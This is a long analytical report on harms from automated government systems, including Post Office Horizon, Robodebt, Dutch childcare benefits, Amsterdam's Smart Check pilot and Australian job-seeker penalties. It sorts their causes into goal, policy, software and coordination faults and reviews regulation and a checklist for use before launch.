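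The High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 faults in Horizon that had effects between 1999 and 2018. At least five did not affect branch accounts, and one entry covers faults that engineers introduced while fixing earlier ones. The "Dalmellington bug", which lasted from 2010 to 2015, affected cash deliveries to small outreach branches. If the screen froze and the clerk pressed Enter again, Horizon could record the delivery more than once. In one case it recorded an £8,000 delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

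Correct code would have prevented these false shortfalls, because Horizon was never meant to count one delivery four times. The High Court found the system "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010 and somewhat better later, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020).

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact, in July 2025. Its chair, Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had died by suicide because of the scandal (The Irish Times, *UK Post Office scandal report finds dozens contemplated suicide over their experiences*, 2025). Another 59 people said they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

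The scale of the suffering also depended on how the Post Office and the courts handled the errors the bugs caused. The Post Office expected subpostmasters to explain shortfalls using records they often could not see, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. As in Robodebt, the burden of proof fell on the person with the least information. A competent investigation would have resolved a £24,000 discrepancy caused by the same bugs with a few phone calls and a correction.

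Arkansas had a smaller software problem. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Nurses had set the hours using their own judgement. The algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment, and each group received a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

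*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that no one in the state could explain to one recipient why their hours had fallen. Lawyers for the recipients eventually discovered that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and did not account properly for diabetes. Because of these errors, hundreds of people received the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

For those people, the system did not follow its instructions. Others lost hours because the algorithm correctly placed them in a group that received less care than their nurse had allowed. Fixing the code would not have helped them, because someone still had to decide how many hours each group should get. Arkansas stopped using the algorithm about three years after introducing it, once a state court had invalidated it.

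### Australia's penalties for job seekers

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is harder to classify. Since July 2018 this largely automated system has managed penalties for job seekers who miss appointments, job applications or other compulsory tasks. After five demerits and two reviews of whether the requirements are suitable, a person enters the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the payment, which cannot restart for four weeks. A person should leave the zone after three months without a failure.

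The system made three kinds of mistake. The dates and numbers in the table come from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), and the causes come from Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), an independent review.

| Mistake | Present from | Fixed | People affected | Did the code depart from its design? |
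| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept people in the penalty zone too long | July 2018 | August 2023 | 1,165 | No |
| Kept people in the zone after officials removed a demerit that had put them there | The repair of the first mistake | April 2024 | 73 | Yes |
| Put people in the zone although officials had removed their fifth demerit | July 2018 | June 2024 | 88 | No |

The department called all three "IT defects", but Deloitte found that two were design flaws from 2018, when developers had translated the policy badly into rules for the software. These two account for 94% of the 1,326 people affected. Deloitte noted the paradox that this finding made the system look more stable technically and its rules less trustworthy. (The firm's longer final report on the framework needs more caution. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department for it after readers found invented references, and the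 Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) is a corrected version, which the department updated again in February 2026.)

These flaws are specification errors, because the 2018 design would have punished the wrong people even if it had been executed perfectly. The policy was to release people after three months, but the developers specified it incorrectly, so the flaws are not evidence that anyone chose a bad goal.

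A separate fault arose when the law changed. Until April 2022, officials had to cancel a payment after a third failure without a reasonable excuse in the penalty zone. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials could decide cancellation was the wrong response. The explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

Neither the software nor the procedure changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official still considered only whether there was a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment at once. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it cancelled 964 people's payments this way, and the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. The software was following its instructions, as it had in 2021, when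 such cancellations were lawful.

The department paused these cancellations in July 2024 and later paused other penalties. Errors in its internal processes still led to 45 cancellations of a type it had already paused. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) points out that job agencies and the automated system could still suspend payments throughout this period.

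The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations confirms that two of the paused penalties returned on 26 October 2026. One cancels the payment of anyone who does not re-engage within four weeks of a suspension, and the other suspends people who refuse work. The cancellations that affected the 964 people remain paused. Duggan, who heads the department, says in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the government has committed to human involvement in key parts of such decisions. Duggan expects the cancellations to resume in early 2027.

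Welfare groups objected that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) puts the number of cancellations under the returning rules at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. If the campaigners' figure is right, the penalty that came back affects far more people than the one still on hold pending safeguards.

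### Faulty learning

A model can also learn something other than its stated target, as when a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. There seems to be no well-documented case of this in a deployed public system. Many of the systems in this report could not have failed this way, because averaging income, adding up cash and counting demerits involve no learning.

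Predictive models in child welfare are better candidates for harm that came from the goal. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 survey that found 11 American states using such models. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse considered the county's risk tool unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways. They had little information about how it worked and made a game of guessing its scores.

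Illinois dropped a child-welfare model in 2017 after it had estimated that more than 4,000 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury within two years. Had those scores been right, about 3,600 of the children would have died or been seriously injured. Absurd scores can come from poor data, a badly chosen target or an inaccurate model. The Illinois scores look more like the result of an inaccurate model than of one that accurately predicted the wrong thing.

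In a hypothetical case of faulty learning, an agency trains a fraud model on five years of correctly labelled claims. During those years a gang filed fraudulent claims on paper, so 30% of paper claims were fraudulent, compared with 2% of online claims. The model learns to flag paper claims, and it does well when the agency tests it on other claims from the same period. After the police arrest the gang, the people who still use paper are mostly elderly and honest, but the model keeps flagging them, and the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent falls from 30% to 2%.

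To diagnose the problem, the agency would need to investigate a random sample of new claims, including honest ones on paper and fraudulent ones submitted online. If the model gave high scores to paper claims rather than fraudulent ones, it would have learned the wrong pattern. The agency could confirm this by retraining the model on the new claims with the same target. If the labels were wrong, retraining would only make the model better at predicting the wrong labels.

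By this test, the American hospital tool had learned correctly. It predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients, and the racial gap shrank when researchers changed what it was trained to predict.

The Dutch childcare model comes closest to faulty learning. Its citizenship indicator, which lost its predictive value over time, resembles the paper forms in the example. But employees had chosen that indicator, and the reviewers' verdicts were an unreliable target. Other cases may go undetected where agencies investigate only the people their models flag.

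### Bad law and policy

Employees, not a computer, decided that a Dutch family with €300 of unproved costs should repay €10,000, under a rule that the highest administrative court upheld for years. In Norway, officials and judges misapplied European law and convicted people of benefit fraud without any predictive model. On this view, the algorithms are a distraction, and a government that wants to avoid another scandal should fix its laws.

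The Dutch numbers support much of this argument. The model only chose files for checking, so in one sense people made every decision to stop or reclaim a benefit. It had selected about 5,500 of the 44,000 compensated parents. Even if NRC was right that 20,000 of those parents were not victims, the model selected at most 23% of the remaining 24,000, so at least three-quarters of the victims seem to have come under suspicion in some other way.

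Computers may still have helped to find some of these parents, since the blacklist and the group investigations also relied on digital records. Nobody seems to have published a count of parents whose cases involved only human judgement.

In the Dutch case, the all-or-nothing rule was also the penalty for failing a check, so blaming the law is much the same as blaming a badly chosen penalty. The argument still rules out the narrower claim that the model's target caused most of the harm.

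Automation made a much bigger difference in Australia. Robodebt raised debts against 433,000 people in a little over four years, or about 100,000 a year. Even if every earlier review had ended in a debt, that is at least five times as many per year as before.

| | Before Robodebt | During Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases started | About 20,000 a year | 20,000 a week from September 2016 |
| Debts | At most about 20,000 a year | About 100,000 people a year |
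| Usual evidence when a person did not reply | Pay details from the employer | Averaged annual income |

DHS could complete at most about 30,000 manual investigations a year. At that rate it would have reached about 130,000 people over the life of the scheme, so on this rough estimate the software accounts for about 300,000 of the 433,000 people. The true number may be lower, because an officer who averages income without investigating needs much less time per file, and the government could have hired more officers.

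Averaging by hand would still have given Deanna Amato a false debt, and staff did raise debts this way in the 2015 pilot. The false debts came from the policy, which automation applied to many more people. Automation also made it cheap to pursue people whom officers had passed over as less suspicious.

The Australian job-seeker system's cancellations hurt people whether or not they were lawful. The system cancelled payments in the same way in March 2022, when the law required it, and in May 2022, when the law no longer allowed automatic cancellation. A person who lost a payment was equally short of money in either month. Following the new law would have spared some of the 964, but nobody knows how many.

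### Failures of coordination

Harm can also arise between offices that are each doing their own job. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, looked for such problems in the Dutch tax administration using systems theoretic process analysis (STPA). Safety engineers developed this method for complex systems such as aircraft, where an accident can happen although no single part has broken. An analysis normally has four steps:

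1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a family wrongly losing its benefit.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back to them.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe, for instance if someone takes it at the wrong time, fails to take it or lets it last too long.
4. Work out what could lead to that, such as missing feedback or a mistaken belief.

Enbergs and colleagues identify three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other fields. One is a lack of coordination between controllers. Several divisions could add and update fraud signals in the central database, each by its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it, which made the data and the decisions based on them less reliable.

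Another cause of harm was a runaway feedback loop. The administration kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and they stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years. Any new signal about someone on the list went to a caseworker for a personal check, which made an incorrect finding of fraud more likely. Until 2019, the administration also used data from the list to train and test the risk models that flagged people.

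Repeated checks can make an honest family look guilty. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding fraud, an honest family that goes through ten independent checks has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being wrongly found fraudulent at least once.

The last mechanism is that people understood the same information differently. Caseworkers ticked a box called "1x1" to show that a case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed about what the tick meant and took it as proof of fraud. They therefore refused a personal payment plan to people who might only have made a mistake on a form. This could ruin someone even when both the caseworker and the debt collector had followed their instructions.

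The analysis explains harm that a search for a bad goal would miss, since nobody set out to deny payment plans to people awaiting assessment. But it does not measure how many families each mechanism harmed, and the severity of the harm depended on the repayment rule, which fixing the database and the box would not have changed.

Poor coordination also explains the unlawful cancellations in Australia better than the goal does. The department's policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. Neither group checked. The department told the Ombudsman that it had not envisaged any change to its processes.

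### What it means to follow a goal

Robodebt raised debts as DHS intended, but it broke the social security law that DHS was supposed to apply, and it lost money, contrary to the budget forecast. It followed its goal only if that goal was to complete reviews and raise debts.

This ambiguity is a serious objection to blaming the goal, because computers always carry out some instruction. Horizon was executing its code when it recorded one delivery four times. If critics can pick the level of instruction after the event, they can say of any failure that the system followed its instructions, which doesn't explain why it failed.

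A more useful test is whether someone with authority chose the harmful feature, or knew about it and kept it. Nobody chose Horizon's duplicate deliveries or decided that Australian job seekers should stay in the penalty zone too long. DHS did choose averaging, and kept it after lawyers warned that it might be unlawful, because the promised savings depended on it. Robodebt's illegality therefore does not rule out its goal as a cause of the harm, since officials followed the savings target when it conflicted with the law.

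By the same test, a bug can become a policy if an organisation knows that its figures may be false and still demands money because of them. The harm then no longer comes only from the code. Henderson Chambers notes that the Post Office recognised shortcomings in Horizon in internal documents, although it defended the system in court. This differs from an honest misjudgement, such as that of the Australian employment department's IT team, which noticed the penalty-zone fault in 2020 but misunderstood its significance. Three more years passed before anyone identified the effect on payments.

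The table below sorts the main cases by the source of the harm. "Goal" covers the objective, formula or target variable, and "policy" covers laws, penalties and the rules for handling disputes. A case is mixed if correcting one fault would probably have prevented a substantial part of the harm but left another substantial part. No case belongs under faulty learning.

| Case | Source of fault | Reason |
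| --- | --- | --- |
| American hospital tool | Goal | It predicted cost accurately, but hospitals needed to know about illness |
| UK liver scheme | Goal | The five-year limit leaves out most of what young patients gain |
| England's 2020 exam grades | Goal | Matching schools' past results held back exceptional pupils |
| US tax-credit audits | Mixed: mainly goal, also prediction errors | The model targeted overclaimed credits, and inaccurate predictions seem to have widened the racial gap |
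| Robodebt | Mixed: goal and policy | The savings depended on unlawful averaging, and people had to disprove their debts |
| Michigan's fraud findings | Mixed: goal and policy | Spreading income created false overpayments, and the agency treated silence as fraud |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Mixed: mainly policy, also goal and coordination | The all-or-nothing rule did most of the damage, while poor targets and misread signals exposed more families to it |
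| Job-seeker penalties, 2018 design | Goal, by mistake | Developers mistranslated a policy, and a later bug affected 73 more people |
| Job-seeker cancellations, 2022–24 | Mixed: policy and coordination | The law changed, but the procedure and software did not |
| Arkansas home care | Mixed: software and policy | Coding errors cut some people's hours, and the fixed allocation cut others' |
| Horizon | Mixed: software and policy | Bugs created false shortfalls, and the Post Office made subpostmasters answer for them |
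| Norwegian benefit convictions | Policy | Officials and courts misapplied European law |
| Dutch fraud scorecard | Unknown | Nobody tested its scores against real outcomes |

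## Attempts to choose better goals and to control their use

Replacing a bad target can work, as researchers showed by having a hospital model predict illness instead of cost and a tax model predict missing revenue instead of errors. Starting in 2019, with the childcare-benefits scandal in mind, Amsterdam took on the harder task of building a new welfare model, Smart Check, and running it on real applicants.

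### Smart Check's goal and its target

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations.

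Smart Check was meant to do the caseworker's initial review of applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It was not trying to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to a companion article from the Pulitzer Center. The city's objective was much better than a count of debts because it penalized unnecessary investigations. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million annually.

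The target variable was a weak proxy for the goal. The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that this label depended on staff's subjective judgement (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). More than half of the training cases had the label, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned from files in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants.

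The model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

### The attempt to remove bias

The city decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of applicants for investigation in every group. Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results by citizenship, which work out as follows.

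| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch citizens | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all those flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the city's measure, in the second row, but against Dutch citizens by the measure in the third row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong.

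No adjustment could have made the two groups equal on every measure of fairness, because about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigating. If the team had cut the number of wrongly flagged foreigners from 177 to 137, to match the Dutch figure, the model would still have flagged 34% of the foreigners who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. The city's definition of fairness was defensible, but an honest foreign applicant could reasonably have preferred a different one.

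The team tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among people whose applications had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and it did the opposite among people whose applications had not. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and afterwards that gap nearly vanished. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city did not notice, because it had not tested for bias based on whether applicants had children.

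### What the recipients' council objected to

In late 2021 the team presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that processing every applicant's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also called the use of age discriminatory and worried about the lack of democratic control.

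The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead, even though the council had objected to scoring applicants at all. The city's account of the project on openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the model's development, which is fair only with regard to the variables. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. Elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

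Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. In its published decision, the city said it did so because an evaluation had found that the council system was not working properly, and that it would prepare a new one (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

### The pilot

The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, it mostly led to more investigations, while the likelihood that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners.

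The excess flags probably came from too low a threshold, which the city could have fixed by raising it. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 200 people out of equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean about 110 women and 90 men, and a difference that large is not unusual without real bias. This may be why the city's final evaluation, as openresearch.amsterdam reports it, found the bias test inconclusive.

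According to the same account, the model performed better than the old method, with fewer false positives. That is hard to reconcile with the journalists' finding of more flags and an unchanged hit rate, which together mean more false positives. The journalists' version seems better supported, since they designed the tests and published the results. The city had to run the tests, however, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

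In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project manager wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Money was probably not the obstacle, since the city put the cost at roughly €535,000, less than three months of projected savings.

Amsterdam set a good aim but then spent most of its effort on fixing the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. The techniques would be similar, but someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

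After the pilot stopped, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

Even so, the pilot is a rare case of a government stopping a system because of its own tests. The team had decided in advance to judge the model on bias and performance, and the city dropped it within months when it failed. Robodebt's managers counted reviews and savings, and had no comparable result that would have made them stop.

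### Actual pay instead of averages

Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday through a system called Single Touch Payroll, and Services Australia uses the figures when people on benefits report their income. Since December 2020, the law has generally counted wages when the employer pays them instead of when the person earns them, so recipients can copy a number from a payslip without working out which days it covers.

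Payday records would show when the hypothetical student who worked before claiming benefit was paid. This would remove the false debt, apart from any effect of a final payment that arrived after the claim began. The records would also show the fruit picker's full debt, most of which averaging missed.

Using accurate income figures did not guarantee a lawful calculation. Before the 2020 change, officials often had a genuine payslip for a pay period that overlapped two benefit fortnights, and they divided the income between the two. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that this practice, known as income apportionment, was also unlawful.

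Better pay data changes the proxy but not the goal or the penalty. Payroll records contain employers' mistakes and miss self-employment and cash jobs, yet recipients still bear the burden of proof if an agency presumes those records are correct. Perfect income data would not have helped the Dutch family that could not prove €300 of childcare costs, or the job seekers whose penalties depended on missed appointments. Better data also makes small discrepancies easier to find, so an agency that still had a savings target could use it to pursue thousands of debts that were real but hardly worth collecting.

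### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The developer must manage risks, check data quality, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before using such a system, a public body must assess whom it could harm and how, and decide what to do if that happens. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

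These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

In an answer to parliament, the Dutch government gave data, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity as examples of the draft law's requirements (Tweede Kamer, 2022). None of these concerns the choice of goal. The final Act goes a little further by requiring developers to document what they designed the system to optimise and their assumptions about what the data measure. Under such a rule, the maker of the American hospital tool would have had to write down that it was using cost to represent medical need, which might have been enough for someone to spot the problem.

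But the Act does not require an outsider to judge whether the documented goal serves its purpose. Developers of benefit systems carry out the required assessment themselves. The Act bans only a few purposes, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. That ban has applied since February 2025.

The EU AI Act also has a large gap in coverage, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. On that reading, the Act would cover the Dutch childcare model, which learned from data, but not Robodebt, which only did set calculations and sent letters.

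### Dutch registers and impact assessments

The Netherlands publishes descriptions of government algorithms in a national register. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, describes the model's purpose and data and explains who makes the final decision. It also lists a data protection assessment and an IAMA, a Dutch assessment of human rights and algorithms.

IAMA starts with questions about why an organisation wants an algorithm and what goal it should serve, then covers data, accuracy and rights. Its weakness is that the organisation proposing the system answers the questions. Smart Check went through this assessment, but recipients and de Zwart still had to raise the objection to scoring every applicant.

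A register entry can also mislead if it is out of date. Amsterdam abandoned the Smart Check model over its pilot results, but when the city last changed the model's entry almost two years later, in September 2025, the entry still described the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. Another of Amsterdam's entries covers a facial-comparison system that the city uses to help prevent identity fraud. The register classes the system as "impactful", but the field for an impact assessment is blank. Someone may have carried one out, but a citizen cannot tell from the register.

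An evaluation by Gemeente Rotterdam, the city government, found that staff had done a lot to govern algorithms but had written little of it down, and that awareness within the organisation was still inadequate.

### Australia's unfinished framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, two of which dealt directly with automated decisions. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework in which people could seek review, agencies would explain their automation in plain language, and independent experts could inspect the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body that could audit automated decisions for technical faults, fairness, bias and "client usability", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

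Publishing the rules would have done the most to expose Robodebt, because any welfare lawyer could have spotted the flaw in income averaging. The proposed audits focus on how a system performs, so an auditor could carry one out thoroughly without asking whether a savings target made sense.

Progress has been slow. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the recommendation to consider a framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation on transparency and safeguards held from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work to develop a framework for federal agencies (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Tim Ayres, the industry minister, told The Nightly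 that there would be a clear code of practice across the public service (*AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*).

Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* obliges agencies to help the Ombudsman with investigations. This should make it harder for them to withhold legal advice from the Ombudsman, as happened in 2017. It could therefore help expose a badly chosen goal, but only after somebody has complained.

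Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she points to an algorithm that set older people's aged-care funding for most of a year, during which no official could override a wrong result. The government agreed to allow overrides after an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, but Chaney says staff can still step in only when a result is "clearly incorrect". The usual argument for removing discretion is that people with the same needs should get the same help, whoever assesses them. That is a good reason to limit overrides, but not to ban them while a new formula is unproven.

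Chaney's bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, let officials override high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says the government has still made no commitment to safeguards. That is a bit harsh, since the government promised in July to develop a framework, but that promise is close to its position in 2023.

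Even good review rights depend on people knowing that something has gone wrong. The law article *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) tests the safeguards with a thought experiment about a flawed new system, starting with how citizens would discover that automation might be the problem.

### The 2026 disability-insurance law

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and had 774,456 participants in March 2026. In August, Parliament passed a law to slow its growth. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) reports that the government expects to spend A$37.8 billion less over four years than it otherwise would. The government also expects the scheme to have about 600,000 participants by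 the end of the decade, compared with earlier projections of more than 900,000.

The government has a serious case for the new law. NDIS spending rose by 11.3% in the year to March, above the 8% target, and it will keep rising under the law, but more slowly. In *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, Butler, the minister responsible, argues that the changes make the scheme safer, clearer and more sustainable. Much of the savings comes from changes to eligibility and support that Parliament debated openly, whereas Robodebt's savings depended on a method that officials hid from Cabinet.

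Part of the original bill resembled the Dutch all-or-nothing rule. Participants who could not produce a required record of a payment would have had to repay the money. Someone who spent A$900 on a support worker and lost the invoice would have owed A$900, even if nobody doubted that the worker had come. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warned that this could be "a very blunt instrument" that punished people for honest mistakes.

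The government then softened the rule. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, must tell people that a debt exists and why. Participants have 28 days to respond. They still bear the burden of proof, but if they have lost an invoice, they can now offer other evidence that they received the service. The agency can also waive debts of less than A$500 that would cost too much to recover.

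The dispute over automation is harder to judge because the two sides are partly talking about different things. The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes computers doing administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments, with safeguards. Critics are more concerned about planning, which decides how much support a person gets. In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) reports that nobody has yet validated the algorithm the government plans to use to set funding. The new planning process begins in April 2027.

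As introduced, the bill allowed automatic approval of plans made under the existing rules and let the minister extend automation to other kinds of decisions, which the explanatory notes said might include the new planning process. The government replied that the minister would authorise automation only after work to establish that it was appropriate. Senator David Pocock still found the automation provisions unacceptable, according to Ability News' *The end of the NDIS*.

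Some of the criticism is overstated. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) says that the law takes 240,000 people off the scheme and removes the right of appeal. The Parliamentary Library's figures imply about 174,000 fewer participants than now, and people can still seek review when the agency refuses to reassess their plan. But the concern about an unvalidated formula doesn't depend on those claims.

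The agency has to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week is enough time to read a description, but too short to test a funding formula on a few hundred real cases. An independent review in 2029 will be much more useful for questioning the goal, because it has to examine participants' access, outcomes and rights of appeal. But by then the new planning rules may have been used to set people's budgets for two years.

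### A checklist for use before launch

These questions could go to someone outside the team that wants the system, with the power to delay it until the answers are satisfactory.

1. What would the system do if it worked perfectly, and would the people it affects accept that purpose? Amsterdam's recipients could change the list of variables, but not the decision to score applicants.
2. Who bears a false positive, and what happens to them in the first week? An unnecessary letter about unclaimed benefits is a nuisance, while a home visit or a stopped payment can do real harm.
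3. What does the recorded target or figure mean, and who has checked it against cases chosen at random? Smart Check learned from staff's judgements about people they had already picked out for investigation.
4. What is not counted? Amsterdam did not test for bias against parents, and a figure for disability savings leaves out the help that people go without.
5. Who must prove what, and can they get the evidence? If the agency can obtain a payroll record or ask a support worker, it should do so before it demands money.
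6. Does the budget already depend on the answer? If the promised savings disappear when the method turns out to be wrong or unlawful, officials will find it hard to admit the problem.
7. What result would stop the system, who will look for it, and by what date? The answer should be a number written down before launch, such as a minimum hit rate or a maximum share of debts overturned, and the person who checks it should not be the one who promised the savings.
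8. What will replace the system if it stops? Amsterdam went back to caseworkers with biases of their own, so the fallback needs the same tests.
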